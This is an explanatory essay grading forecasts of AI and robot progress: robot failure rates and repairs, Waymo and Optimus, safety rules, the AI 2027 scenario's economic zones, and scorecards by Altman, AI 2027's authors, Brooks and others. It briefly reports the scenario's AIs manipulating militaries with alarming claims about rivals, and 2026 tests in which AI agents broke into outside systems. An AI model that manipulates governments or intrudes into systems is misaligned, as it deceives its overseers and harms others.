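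People don't always catch AI's mistakes. Asséo and Candelon describe a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On a task just beyond the abilities of GPT-4, an early chatbot model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

Firms also have to reorganise before AI saves them much. They need to connect it to their records, decide who is responsible for its output, and change how people have done their jobs for years. Tawil describes this as a separate obstacle from weak or unreliable models, so adoption could stay slow even after the models are good enough.

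Slow adoption is a better argument against a sudden loss of office jobs than against an early intelligence explosion. The feedback loop in *AI 2027* needs only one company to use AI well, the one that builds it. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI companies will release few new models during the explosion because they would rather use their resources to speed it up. Other firms still matter indirectly because their spending helps pay for the chips.

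### Failures, batteries and repairs

People can often fix software failures remotely, but someone may have to be in the room to help a robot that has dropped a part behind a pump.

A robot that performs 500 actions in an eight-hour shift and succeeds at 99 per cent of them fails five times a shift. If a person needs six minutes to fix each failure, that is half an hour of work, so one attendant could look after up to 16 robots in the same hall, provided their failures never overlap. If the robots are spread across 16 small workshops, each workshop needs somebody on hand. The same robot could therefore replace most of the workers in a large warehouse but hardly anyone in a small workshop. At 99.9 per cent, it would fail once every two shifts, and a travelling attendant might be enough if the work could wait.

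This assumes that the robot notices its failures. If it leaves a bolt loose and moves on, somebody has to inspect all 500 actions, much as the engineer has to check the whole maintenance plan.

Charging and repairs reduce the hours a robot can work. In Cotra and Lee's interview, Lee contrasted the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. A robot that works for two hours and then charges for one is available 16 hours a day. Swapping batteries would recover most of the lost time, but it would require extra batteries and something to swap them.

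Wear is harder to avoid because a humanoid has so many moving parts. If it has 30 motorised joints and each fails on average once every five years, some joint will fail about every two months. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If each week of service led to three days of repairs, the robot would work an average of about 11 hours a day after allowing for charging breaks. Forethought estimated that a humanoid could pay for itself in five months, assuming it worked day and night. At 11 hours a day, that would take nearly 11 months, not counting the cost of repairs.

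Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate the trend in robot production, as they do for solar panels, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once mass production is under way, but thought it much harder to predict when robots will last long enough to be worth buying. Solar panels have few moving parts, so their record is little help in predicting how quickly engineers can make a durable robot elbow.

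Short-lived robots could still be useful. Lee said an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could keep repairing or replacing them even if they broke down every week. An economy with millions of such robots would need a large repair industry, and people would have to do the repairs until robots could.

### Waymo and Starship

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. By the company's figures, it had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and about 2,500 that November. Five years after the system was good enough to carry the public without a driver, the fleet was still tiny compared with the number of taxis and ride-hailing cars in the United States.

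Waymo's fleet grew from 1,500 to 2,500 cars in six months, which is equivalent to doubling every eight months. At that pace it would take nearly six more years to reach a million cars. This fits Lee's view that Waymo will need years to expand to the point where most taxis are driverless, because it has to get cars built and win approval from regulators. It also needs depots, chargers and cleaners in every city, while a software company can offer a new program to customers in all those cities on the same day.

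Starship makes a much simpler robot, a box on wheels that delivers meals along pavements at about four miles an hour. Lee saw the robots at George Mason University in Virginia around 2020 and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. In October 2025 the company said it had more than 2,700 robots and planned to have more than 12,000 by 2027. Lee said in the interview that Starship had grown far bigger but its robots still weren't everywhere.

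He could not say exactly why, since the hardware worked and didn't need a major breakthrough. He suspects that it took a lot of engineering to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch wasn't very profitable. If so, humanoids could have similar trouble, because they have far more parts to maintain than Starship's robots. But a humanoid that could do skilled work would earn much more per hour than a lunch delivery robot, which would pay for a lot of maintenance.

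Lee chose these examples to explain his scepticism, but other robots have spread faster. Factories make tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners a year, and Asséo and Candelon consider cleaning and inspection robots already in use at scale. To forecast how fast a new robot will spread, it may be safest to compare it with machines whose failures do similar harm, because a vacuum cleaner that gets stuck harms nobody, while a driverless car can kill someone.

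### Permits, liability and safety standards

Industrial robots have traditionally worked behind fences, with gates that stop the machine when opened. A robot that shares a space with people needs other safeguards, such as slowing or stopping when someone comes near, or limiting the force of any contact.

Stopping a humanoid safely is more complicated. If an emergency switch cuts the power to an arm bolted to the floor, the arm stays where it is, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the switch. Rachman and colleagues mention that a strong wind can confuse even an advanced humanoid. In 2025, the main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, got a major revision, but engineers were still drafting a separate standard for robots that have to keep their balance.

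The rules differ between the main markets:

| Place | Rules that affect robots working near people |
|---|---|
| United States | No federal safety law specifically for humanoids. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and usually follow voluntary industry standards. |
| European Union | A new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess some safety functions that use machine learning. A directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 2026, covers software as well as hardware. |
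| China | The industry ministry set up a committee on humanoid standards in late 2025 and published a framework for those standards in early 2026. |

The American approach lets a company put a robot to work sooner, but leaves more for courts to settle after an accident. If a humanoid crushes a fitter's foot, the plant, the robot's manufacturer and the company that supplied its AI model could all blame one another. Europe's new liability rules let an injured person claim for a defective product, including its software, without proving that the maker was careless. This gives manufacturers a reason to wait for more evidence of safety. China's framework is mainly a plan for writing standards, so its effect depends on how strict the standards are and whether regulators make them compulsory.

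Local permission can add delay. In California, a driverless taxi company needs permits from two state agencies, one responsible for vehicles and the other for paid passenger services. A humanoid robot that stays inside one factory doesn't need these permits, which is another reason to expect robots in factories before public places.

Evidence of safety takes time to collect, but less time if there are many robots. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million working hours. The manufacturer would need about three million hours without a serious injury. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take 150 days to reach that total, and ten thousand would take 15 days. But somebody has to allow the first thousand robots near people before that evidence exists. A major software update might also require a new test, because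 it could change how the robot behaves.

### How AI 2027 gets round the limits

In the race ending of AI 2027, governments waive the usual rules in special economic zones, which removes many of these obstacles. The rival AIs create much of the fear that leads governments to set up the zones. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States.

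Investors put in trillions of dollars, and very high pay attracts the builders. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. The zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster. By late 2029 the zones are crowded, and other countries readily accept new ones because the early investors have become so rich.

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the zones suit this scenario. If superintelligent AI arrives while the rest of the economy is much as it is today, a government can give it empty desert to fill with factories. The first factories might be harder to separate from ordinary life, because they would probably be converted car plants staffed by people in a city such as Detroit. Alexander suggests a zone there could cover a few blocks.

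Inside a zone, a government could approve a power station in a day, and if the zone were in an empty desert, its robots would not endanger the public. But in *AI 2027* the zones are full of human builders at first, so keeping robots from hurting people would be hardest when the robots were newest. According to a footnote in the scenario, the young robot economy also depends on shipments from outside. A gearbox factory or copper mine outside the zone would still need its own permits and workers, unless governments relaxed the rules there too.

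### Competition and the pace of institutions

Alexander gives a reason to think governments would relax rules that slow the use of AI. If full use of superintelligent AI let an economy grow by 50 per cent a year, and limited use by only 25 per cent, a country that held back for more than a year or so would fall dangerously far behind its rival. He also expects superintelligent AI to be very persuasive, which would help it win political support.

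Alexander's historical example is Willow Run, the bomber factory Ford built for the American government during the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and official support, as the zones would. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent AI could make a similar transition in about one year. Alexander co-wrote the scenario but is sceptical of this step, though he says he has only vague heuristics to support his objection.

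In a critique of *AI 2027*, The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) accepts that AI might become better than people at everything that doesn't require a body, but argues that this would not immediately change the world. Officials might panic and shut the project down, or fail to notice its importance. Protesters might demand protection for their jobs, and workers in their fifties would not quickly abandon procedures older than they are. The article lists many sources of delay but doesn't estimate how long any would last. Several could disappear if governments came to see faster automation as a matter of survival.

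The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Texas had welcomed the AI industry, yet its governor paused approvals for data centres during a national race to build them. Developers then rushed to get permits before his successor took office. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training even though they were competing for customers and investors, but OpenAI resumed within weeks. Rivalry did not prevent any of these pauses, though it probably helped keep some of them short. No government believed at the time that a few months' delay could make it lose a war, so these decisions are weak evidence about how governments would behave in *AI 2027*.

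Competition has less effect on delays that come from the physical world. Even in the scenario, where AI advises the government and new medicines arrive every week, drug approval remains "excruciatingly slow". Testing robots for wear also takes time. A company that runs a thousand new robots for a month collects 83 robot-years of experience, which is plenty for finding common faults, but it can't directly observe what happens to an elbow motor in its third year. Engineers can speed up some kinds of wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, and a superintelligent AI might predict the rest from a good model of the materials. It could also design robots with cheap joints that other robots replace every month, so that no joint has to last for years, but this would require many more joints.

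## How the forecasts have fared so far

By December 2026, the dates for the earliest steps in the staged forecasts had passed. Most of the steps involving robots were forecast for later, but roboticists and companies have been predicting when robots and driverless cars would arrive for decades, and many of those dates have passed.

### How to grade a staged forecast

Anyone judging a forecast needs its original wording, because people tend to remember forecasts as bolder than they were. For example, Altman wrote that robots "may" arrive in 2027, so a critic who says he promised them is misstating his forecast.

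The grader also has to keep ability apart from use, since a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other.

Each step then counts as met, missed, disputed or not yet due. A step is disputed when people roughly agree on what happened but not on whether it fits the forecast's wording.

Some forecasts are easier to get right than others. A forecast that an event will happen "no earlier than" 2028 is wrong only if the event happens sooner, so someone who expects little progress can build up a long run of successes. A single probability can't be right or wrong, but if a forecaster gives ten events a 10 per cent chance each, about one of them should happen.

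Being right about the first step is also only weak evidence that a forecast will be right about the later ones. Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient, but the coding agents of 2025 are consistent with both their views. Suppose someone who expects a short gap between digital and physical automation would have given such agents a 90 per cent chance, and someone who expects a long gap would have said 80 per cent. If the two views seemed equally likely beforehand, the arrival of the agents raises the probability of the short-gap view only from 50 to 53 per cent. Evidence from robots, factories and customers would do much more to show which view is right.

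### Altman's agents and insights

The first step in Altman's forecast was the arrival in 2025 of agents that do real cognitive work. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates a time horizon for each leading AI model. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

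In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which still leaves Opus 4.5 above four hours. Programming work of that length is real cognitive work, so the first step in Altman's forecast counts as met.

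It is less clear how useful the agents were. A model that fails half of its four-hour tasks needs supervision, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) recounts a randomised trial by METR in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's technical staff later reported in a survey that AI roughly doubled their coding speed, but the developers in METR's trial had also believed that AI was saving them time. Altman's remark that scientists were already reporting themselves two or three times more productive is hard to grade because it also rests on self-reports.

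In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The tasks that confirm Altman's first step are therefore too short to measure how much AI has improved since.

Altman expected 2026 to bring systems that can work out novel insights. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because other people can check a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

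A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from the statement as entered. Mathematicians still have to decide whether that statement is the theorem they cared about, whether anyone had proved it before, and whether it matters. Doing this for 722 manuscripts will take a while. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the model, so it is hard to know how many attempts failed for each success.

In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős results. This shows that AI can sometimes settle a question that people have left open, although some of these questions may have stayed open because few people tried them. A list of successes alone can give a misleading idea of the success rate, so it helps that these results also count the 66 questions AI didn't solve.

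Outside mathematics, it can be difficult to say whose insight a discovery was. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

Altman did not say that AI would produce insights often or without help. It appears that the second step, as he worded it, has been met in mathematics but is disputed in laboratory science.

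### What would count as robots in 2027

Altman's third step, robots that can do tasks in the real world, is not due until the end of 2027. In a separate assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain examined how reliable, fast and expensive robots are at particular tasks, and how well they cope with new places and objects. They found that robots that navigate are in commercial use, for example delivering food in several cities, but that robots for most industrial and household tasks are not. Altman presumably meant tasks closer to the industrial and household ones.

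A fair test would be whether an ordinary customer can buy, and would want to keep, a robot that does several kinds of manual work in a building its maker hasn't prepared, without a remote operator. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* suggests looking at contract renewals, the hours the robots work, how often people have to step in, and maintenance and installation costs.

The Mercedes-Benz trial would not pass this test, because it was a pilot of one type of robot with extra training for one job. A robot that sorted brackets, packed boxes and loaded machines in a dozen ordinary factories probably should pass, even if it could not change a pump. If the only new evidence by the end of 2027 is better videos, the forecast should be graded as missed or, given the word "may", at best disputed.

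### How AI 2027's forecasters graded themselves

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it contains so many numbers. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to examine, even if each one is unlikely. He says the overall timeline was close to co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

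In early 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario's 2025 chapters with events. The table shows some of the results. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI fixes faults in real software projects.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
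| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

To combine such results, the graders give each numerical prediction a pace score. The basic idea is

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it really took

A pace of 1 means that events are on schedule. If a measure doubles in nine months in the scenario but takes twelve in reality, its pace is 0.75.

The average was about 65 per cent, but it depends on the method. The mean of the 15 individual predictions is 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. Because seven of the 15 concern computing power, the graders averaged by category instead, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. They were grading their own work and chose the less flattering method, which makes the 65 per cent figure more believable.

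Errors in the original forecast can also distort a score. The graph that accompanied *AI 2027* showed a mistaken curve for METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes four times out of five. Real progress was 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' forecasting model.

The score for AI's effect on research speed has a different flaw, which is that it comes out too low if the scenario's starting estimate was too high. Suppose the scenario had AI making research 1.2 times as fast at the start of 2025 and 1.5 times as fast a year later, while the true figures were 1.05 and 1.2. AI would have become noticeably more useful, but its pace would be zero because it had only just reached the scenario's starting point. Something like this happened. AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high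 because METR's trial had not come out when the scenario did. An outside review on the blog Second Thoughts cited a score of only 17 per cent for this measure, and one of the graders replied that most of the shortfall came from revising the starting estimate.

If AI progressed at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of within 2027. The graders moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

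They later raised the estimated pace to about 75 per cent, and in August 2026 gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent. Some of the increase may be real, but the August review also dropped several predictions that had come due in 2025, including the disappointing test scores, so the figures are not directly comparable. The largest numerical miss in the review was public concern about AI, which had not grown as predicted, according to the survey they used. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which China brings its AI companies together in a national project, also looked wrong.

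In a central run of the model behind the scenario, AI at the end of 2026 can complete 80% of software tasks that take a person about three working weeks, or 120 hours. This prediction may never be properly tested, because METR's current tasks are far too short to confirm it even if an AI had reached that level.

None of these scores covers robots, and there is no particular reason to expect factories to run late by the same proportion as software. If they did, the factory conversions that *AI 2027* schedules for February 2028, 34 months after publication, would begin in January 2029 at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, or in August 2029 at 65 per cent. If superintelligent AI arrived two years late, the gearbox industry could still be less prepared than the scenario assumes, or it could be better prepared because it had two more years to grow.

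The scenario assumed that Tesla and others would have large robot fleets by 2027. That seems doubtful for humanoids, since only about 38,000 were shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 and Tesla has given no output figure.

Future versions of the forecasts may be harder to grade. In August 2026 the forecasters clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. If companies pause training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that year, and a predicted date then passes without the expected advance, it won't be clear whether the forecast was wrong or missed only because its condition was not met.

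### Critics and earlier digital forecasts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI will manage a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, quotes Marcus's narrower prediction that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. Grading these tasks is a useful complement to a pace score because it measures whether AI can do whole jobs well rather than how fast a number is rising. But several of the tasks, such as writing a book of prize-winning quality, need human judges, so their grades could be disputed too.

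*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a blog post by another sceptic, calls the scenario "way off" and predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving and nothing particularly scary will have happened. These predictions are not yet due, but "particularly scary" is so loose that people could already disagree about whether the second has failed. Some would count the 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, while others would say that the companies contained the damage and carried on.

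Sceptics were largely right to doubt the boldest claims about 2025. In 2024, Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this claim as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

Forecasters as a group erred in both directions. In a survey about 2025, the typical forecast was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public interest in AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Respondents expected the best model to score 88 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and it scored 81. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Revenue exceeded the forecast even though the benchmark score fell slightly short, which is another reason to grade forecasts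 of ability and use separately.

A lower test score than forecast doesn't always justify a later date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still expect AGI late, because they doubt that tests measure what matters. Such a person would have little reason to change their date if a score was lower than they forecast.

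Kokotajlo also published an earlier forecast, a 2021 year-by-year account of what he expected up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some mistakes. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The first two mistakes show that he has not always expected events too early. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, is Kokotajlo's co-author and so hardly a neutral judge. All the examples concern software or policy, so they don't show how well Kokotajlo forecasts developments in factories.

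### Moravec's robots and the driverless car

Forecasts of physical machines have a longer and generally worse record. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec expected four generations of general-purpose robots. The first, with roughly the mind of a lizard, would do chores such as vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010. The second, comparable to a mouse, would learn from experience by 2020. The third, comparable to a monkey, would rehearse tasks in simulation by 2030, and the fourth would reason like a person by 2040.

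The first two dates passed without such robots. Nobody sold a machine in 2010 that could do all those chores, and nobody does now. As with welding, specialised machines succeeded first, and robot vacuum cleaners were already common by 2010. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

Robot abilities have also not arrived in the order Moravec predicted. He expected robots to rehearse tasks in simulation only in his third, monkey-like generation, but they already do so. Google's Argon model, for example, practised in simulation before it opened a pedal bin. Engineers have therefore reproduced part of the third generation before finishing the first, lizard-like one. This is a reason to be cautious about any forecast that expects robot abilities to arrive in distinct stages, though it does not affect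 the broader claim that AGI will master digital work first.

Driverless cars attracted more money, and forecasts about them gave more exact dates. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to ride in them within five years. Waymo opened its Phoenix service to the public eight years later. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, but its self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022. In April 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

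These misses differ greatly in size. Brin's date for a first public service was off by three years, but the technology did work. Musk forecast use at scale, which Tesla is still nowhere near. According to company figures reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), Tesla's taxis had driven nearly two million miles in total without supervision by the third quarter of 2026, a distance that a million taxis would cover by driving two miles each.

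Even Waymo's success is open to dispute. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts three groups of people who support its cars: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who advise the cars in unclear situations, and gig workers who go out to fix small problems such as an open door. Brooks also describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many of the cars sent requests to staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up and cars blocked junctions. Waymo's passengers do ride without a driver, which is probably what Brin meant, but a forecast of a taxi service that needs no human help would still be unmet.

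### Optimus and Nvidia's breakthrough

Tesla has revised its targets for its Optimus humanoid several times. In January 2025 Musk forecast that the company would make 10,000 that year, according to *Optimus量产延期，进厂干活的时间表又要推迟了？* (尝鲜派, 2026). He said the total might be only several thousand, but was confident that the robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year. In January 2026 he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in a factory, so even the weaker forecast failed.

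In October 2026 Tesla began making Optimus robots on a production line in Fremont, California, and said they were its first production-quality robots. Tesla published no figures for output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). The line is designed to make a million robots a year, but each robot has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said that the slowest part to arrive would limit the rate of production. Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" to generate training data, so many of the early ones may not do paid work.

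ETV Bharat reports a new Tesla target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, or slightly more than a million a year. In late 2025 Musk had given himself five years to reach a million (聯合新聞網, *特斯拉Optimus人形機器人 拚明年底出貨*), so the new target would get there about three years early. By 4 December 2026 he was saying that large-scale production could come around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026). *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that other companies will have to wait until late 2027 for their first robots, and that Musk gives the hands, durability and AI as reasons. These reasons include both the limits of robots' AI, which Cotra's explanation emphasizes, and the limits of their bodies, which Lee's emphasizes.

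Outside forecasters expected far less than Musk did. In June 2025 Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* gave Tesla a 10 per cent chance of making even 1,000 identical humanoids that work autonomously before 2028. Forecasters were right to doubt his figure for 2025, but 10 per cent may prove too low, since the academy alone would need at least ten times as many robots as the question requires. They were more confident about China, whose industry was already shipping robots while Tesla was mostly announcing them. In September 2025 Metaculus' *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) gave a 95 per cent chance of mass production there by the end of that year. Worldwide production of about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, much of it Chinese, fits that forecast.

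Nvidia's claims are harder to grade, and the fairest grade is "disputed". At CES in January 2025, Jensen Huang said that robotics would soon have its "ChatGPT moment", and a year later he said it had arrived. He never said whether he meant mass adoption or a technical breakthrough. Many millions of people began using ChatGPT within weeks, but general-purpose robots have not spread that way, and most still go to entertainment, research and data collection. Huang has a stronger case if he meant a technical breakthrough, because one model can now control several kinds of robot across hundreds of tasks. Nvidia also benefits from the excitement, since it sells the chips that robot companies use for training.

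Some sceptics underestimated investment in humanoid robots. The yearly State of AI report predicted that it would tail off as companies struggled to find customers, but it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI says it judged the product correctly but not the capital. This matters for staged forecasts because investors who pay for robots before they are useful can shorten the wait for training data and factories.

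### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Many use "no earlier than" dates, which suit a sceptic, but some give dates by which things would happen. In his January 2026 review, he concluded that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

In mid-2026 Brooks graded several of his predictions early, and three of them look likely to hold. He had written that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He had also expected no robot before 2028 that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He says nobody has yet shown a robot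 that does even one of these reliably. The third prediction concerned a robot that carries a parcel from a van and puts it inside the front door, which he says nobody has shown working reliably either.

Another of his predictions on the same page looks wrong. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo's passengers already choose both. Brooks could reply that the cars are not truly driverless because remote staff help them, but he agreed to count such services for his 50-city prediction. By that standard, the 2032 prediction has already failed, and one of the field's best-known sceptics was too pessimistic by several years. He has not marked the prediction either way.

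Brooks also says that he did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket flew 46 times in its first eight years and had reached a total of 582 flights eight years later, which he calculates as growth of 38 per cent a year. The use of a complicated machine can clearly grow faster than an experienced engineer expects. But 38 per cent a year means doubling about every two years, which Brooks considers very fast for complex technology. The humanoid forecasts that depend on a doubling every six to nine months for years assume much faster growth.

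He applies this test to a claim by the chief executive of a humanoid robot company that robots would be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030 implies that factories worldwide would have built only about 4.5 to 7.5 million humanoids by then, even if demand jumped suddenly. The claim is not yet due, but it is among the forecasts most likely to be wrong.

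Brooks's newest prediction is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If he is right, robots won't be changing pumps in cramped bays by then, and Cotra's dates for the physical stage would probably be too early. He has worked on humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them, so he knows the difficulties well, but he also runs a company whose wheeled warehouse robots compete with humanoids for some of the same customers. His prediction is also hard to grade because "pathetic" is vague. He says dexterity may improve markedly, so if a robot hand could free most seized bolts but not thread a needle, both he and his critics might claim to have been right.

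### The grades so far

The last column gives the confidence in each grade, which is not the same as the chance that a forecast will come true.

| Forecast | Date due | Outcome by December 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents that do cognitive work | 2025 | Met, though the agents needed supervision | High |
| Altman: systems that work out novel insights | 2026 | Met in mathematics; disputed in laboratory science | Medium |
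| Altman: robots that do real-world tasks | 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| *AI 2027*: digital chapters so far | 2025–2026 | Behind schedule, at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace | Medium |
| *AI 2027*: robot economy | 2028–2029 | Not yet due | – |
| Moravec: first two generations of general-purpose robots | 2010 and 2020 | Missed; only specialised machines arrived | High |
| Brin: driverless rides for ordinary people | 2017 | Missed by three years | High |
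| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed | High |
| Musk: thousands of Optimus robots doing useful work | 2025 | Missed | High |
| Musk: 20,000 Optimus robots a week | End of 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| Nvidia: a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics | January 2026 | Disputed, because the claim has no clear test | Low |
| State of AI: investment in humanoids tails off | 2025 | Missed; investment doubled | High |
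| Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 big American cities | Until 2028 | Almost certain to be right | High |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops | Until 2032 | Missed if remote help is allowed | Medium |

Most forecasts about digital work have been too optimistic by months or a few years, and some were too cautious. Forecasts that general-purpose robots would be doing useful work by a given date have all been wrong so far. The sample is small, though, and is skewed towards famous claims, which are often the boldest.

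### Robotics questions opened in 2026

With their report on robot production in April 2026, Denain and Rivière announced a set of forecasting questions about robots, run jointly by Epoch AI and Metaculus. These are easier to grade than most of the forecasts above because they specify a task. A Metaculus page for the user exmateriae showed these estimates in mid-October 2026:

| Task for robots working on their own | Estimated date | Forecasters |
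|---|---|---|
| Build IKEA furniture | November 2029 | 32 |
| Build a personal computer | February 2030 | 23 |
| Build a small house | August 2032 | 16 |

The questions on furniture and computers require commercially available robots, so a laboratory video would not be enough. If Altman's forecast of robots in 2027 comes true in any strong sense, the furniture question should resolve about two years earlier than forecasters expect.

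Some estimates have already moved. In June, the Metaculus forecast for when commercially available robots will be able to build a personal computer was August 2030, six months later than the date forecast in October. An older Metaculus question asks whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. The forecast probability rose from 48 per cent in September 2025 to 74 per cent in July 2026.

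On the series' industrial questions, forecasters gave a 60 per cent chance that before 2031 a government or company will launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing, and expected Chinese firms to supply about two-thirds of the world's precision gearboxes by the end of 2030. Only 21 people had answered the first question and 11 the second, so a few new forecasters could shift either figure considerably.
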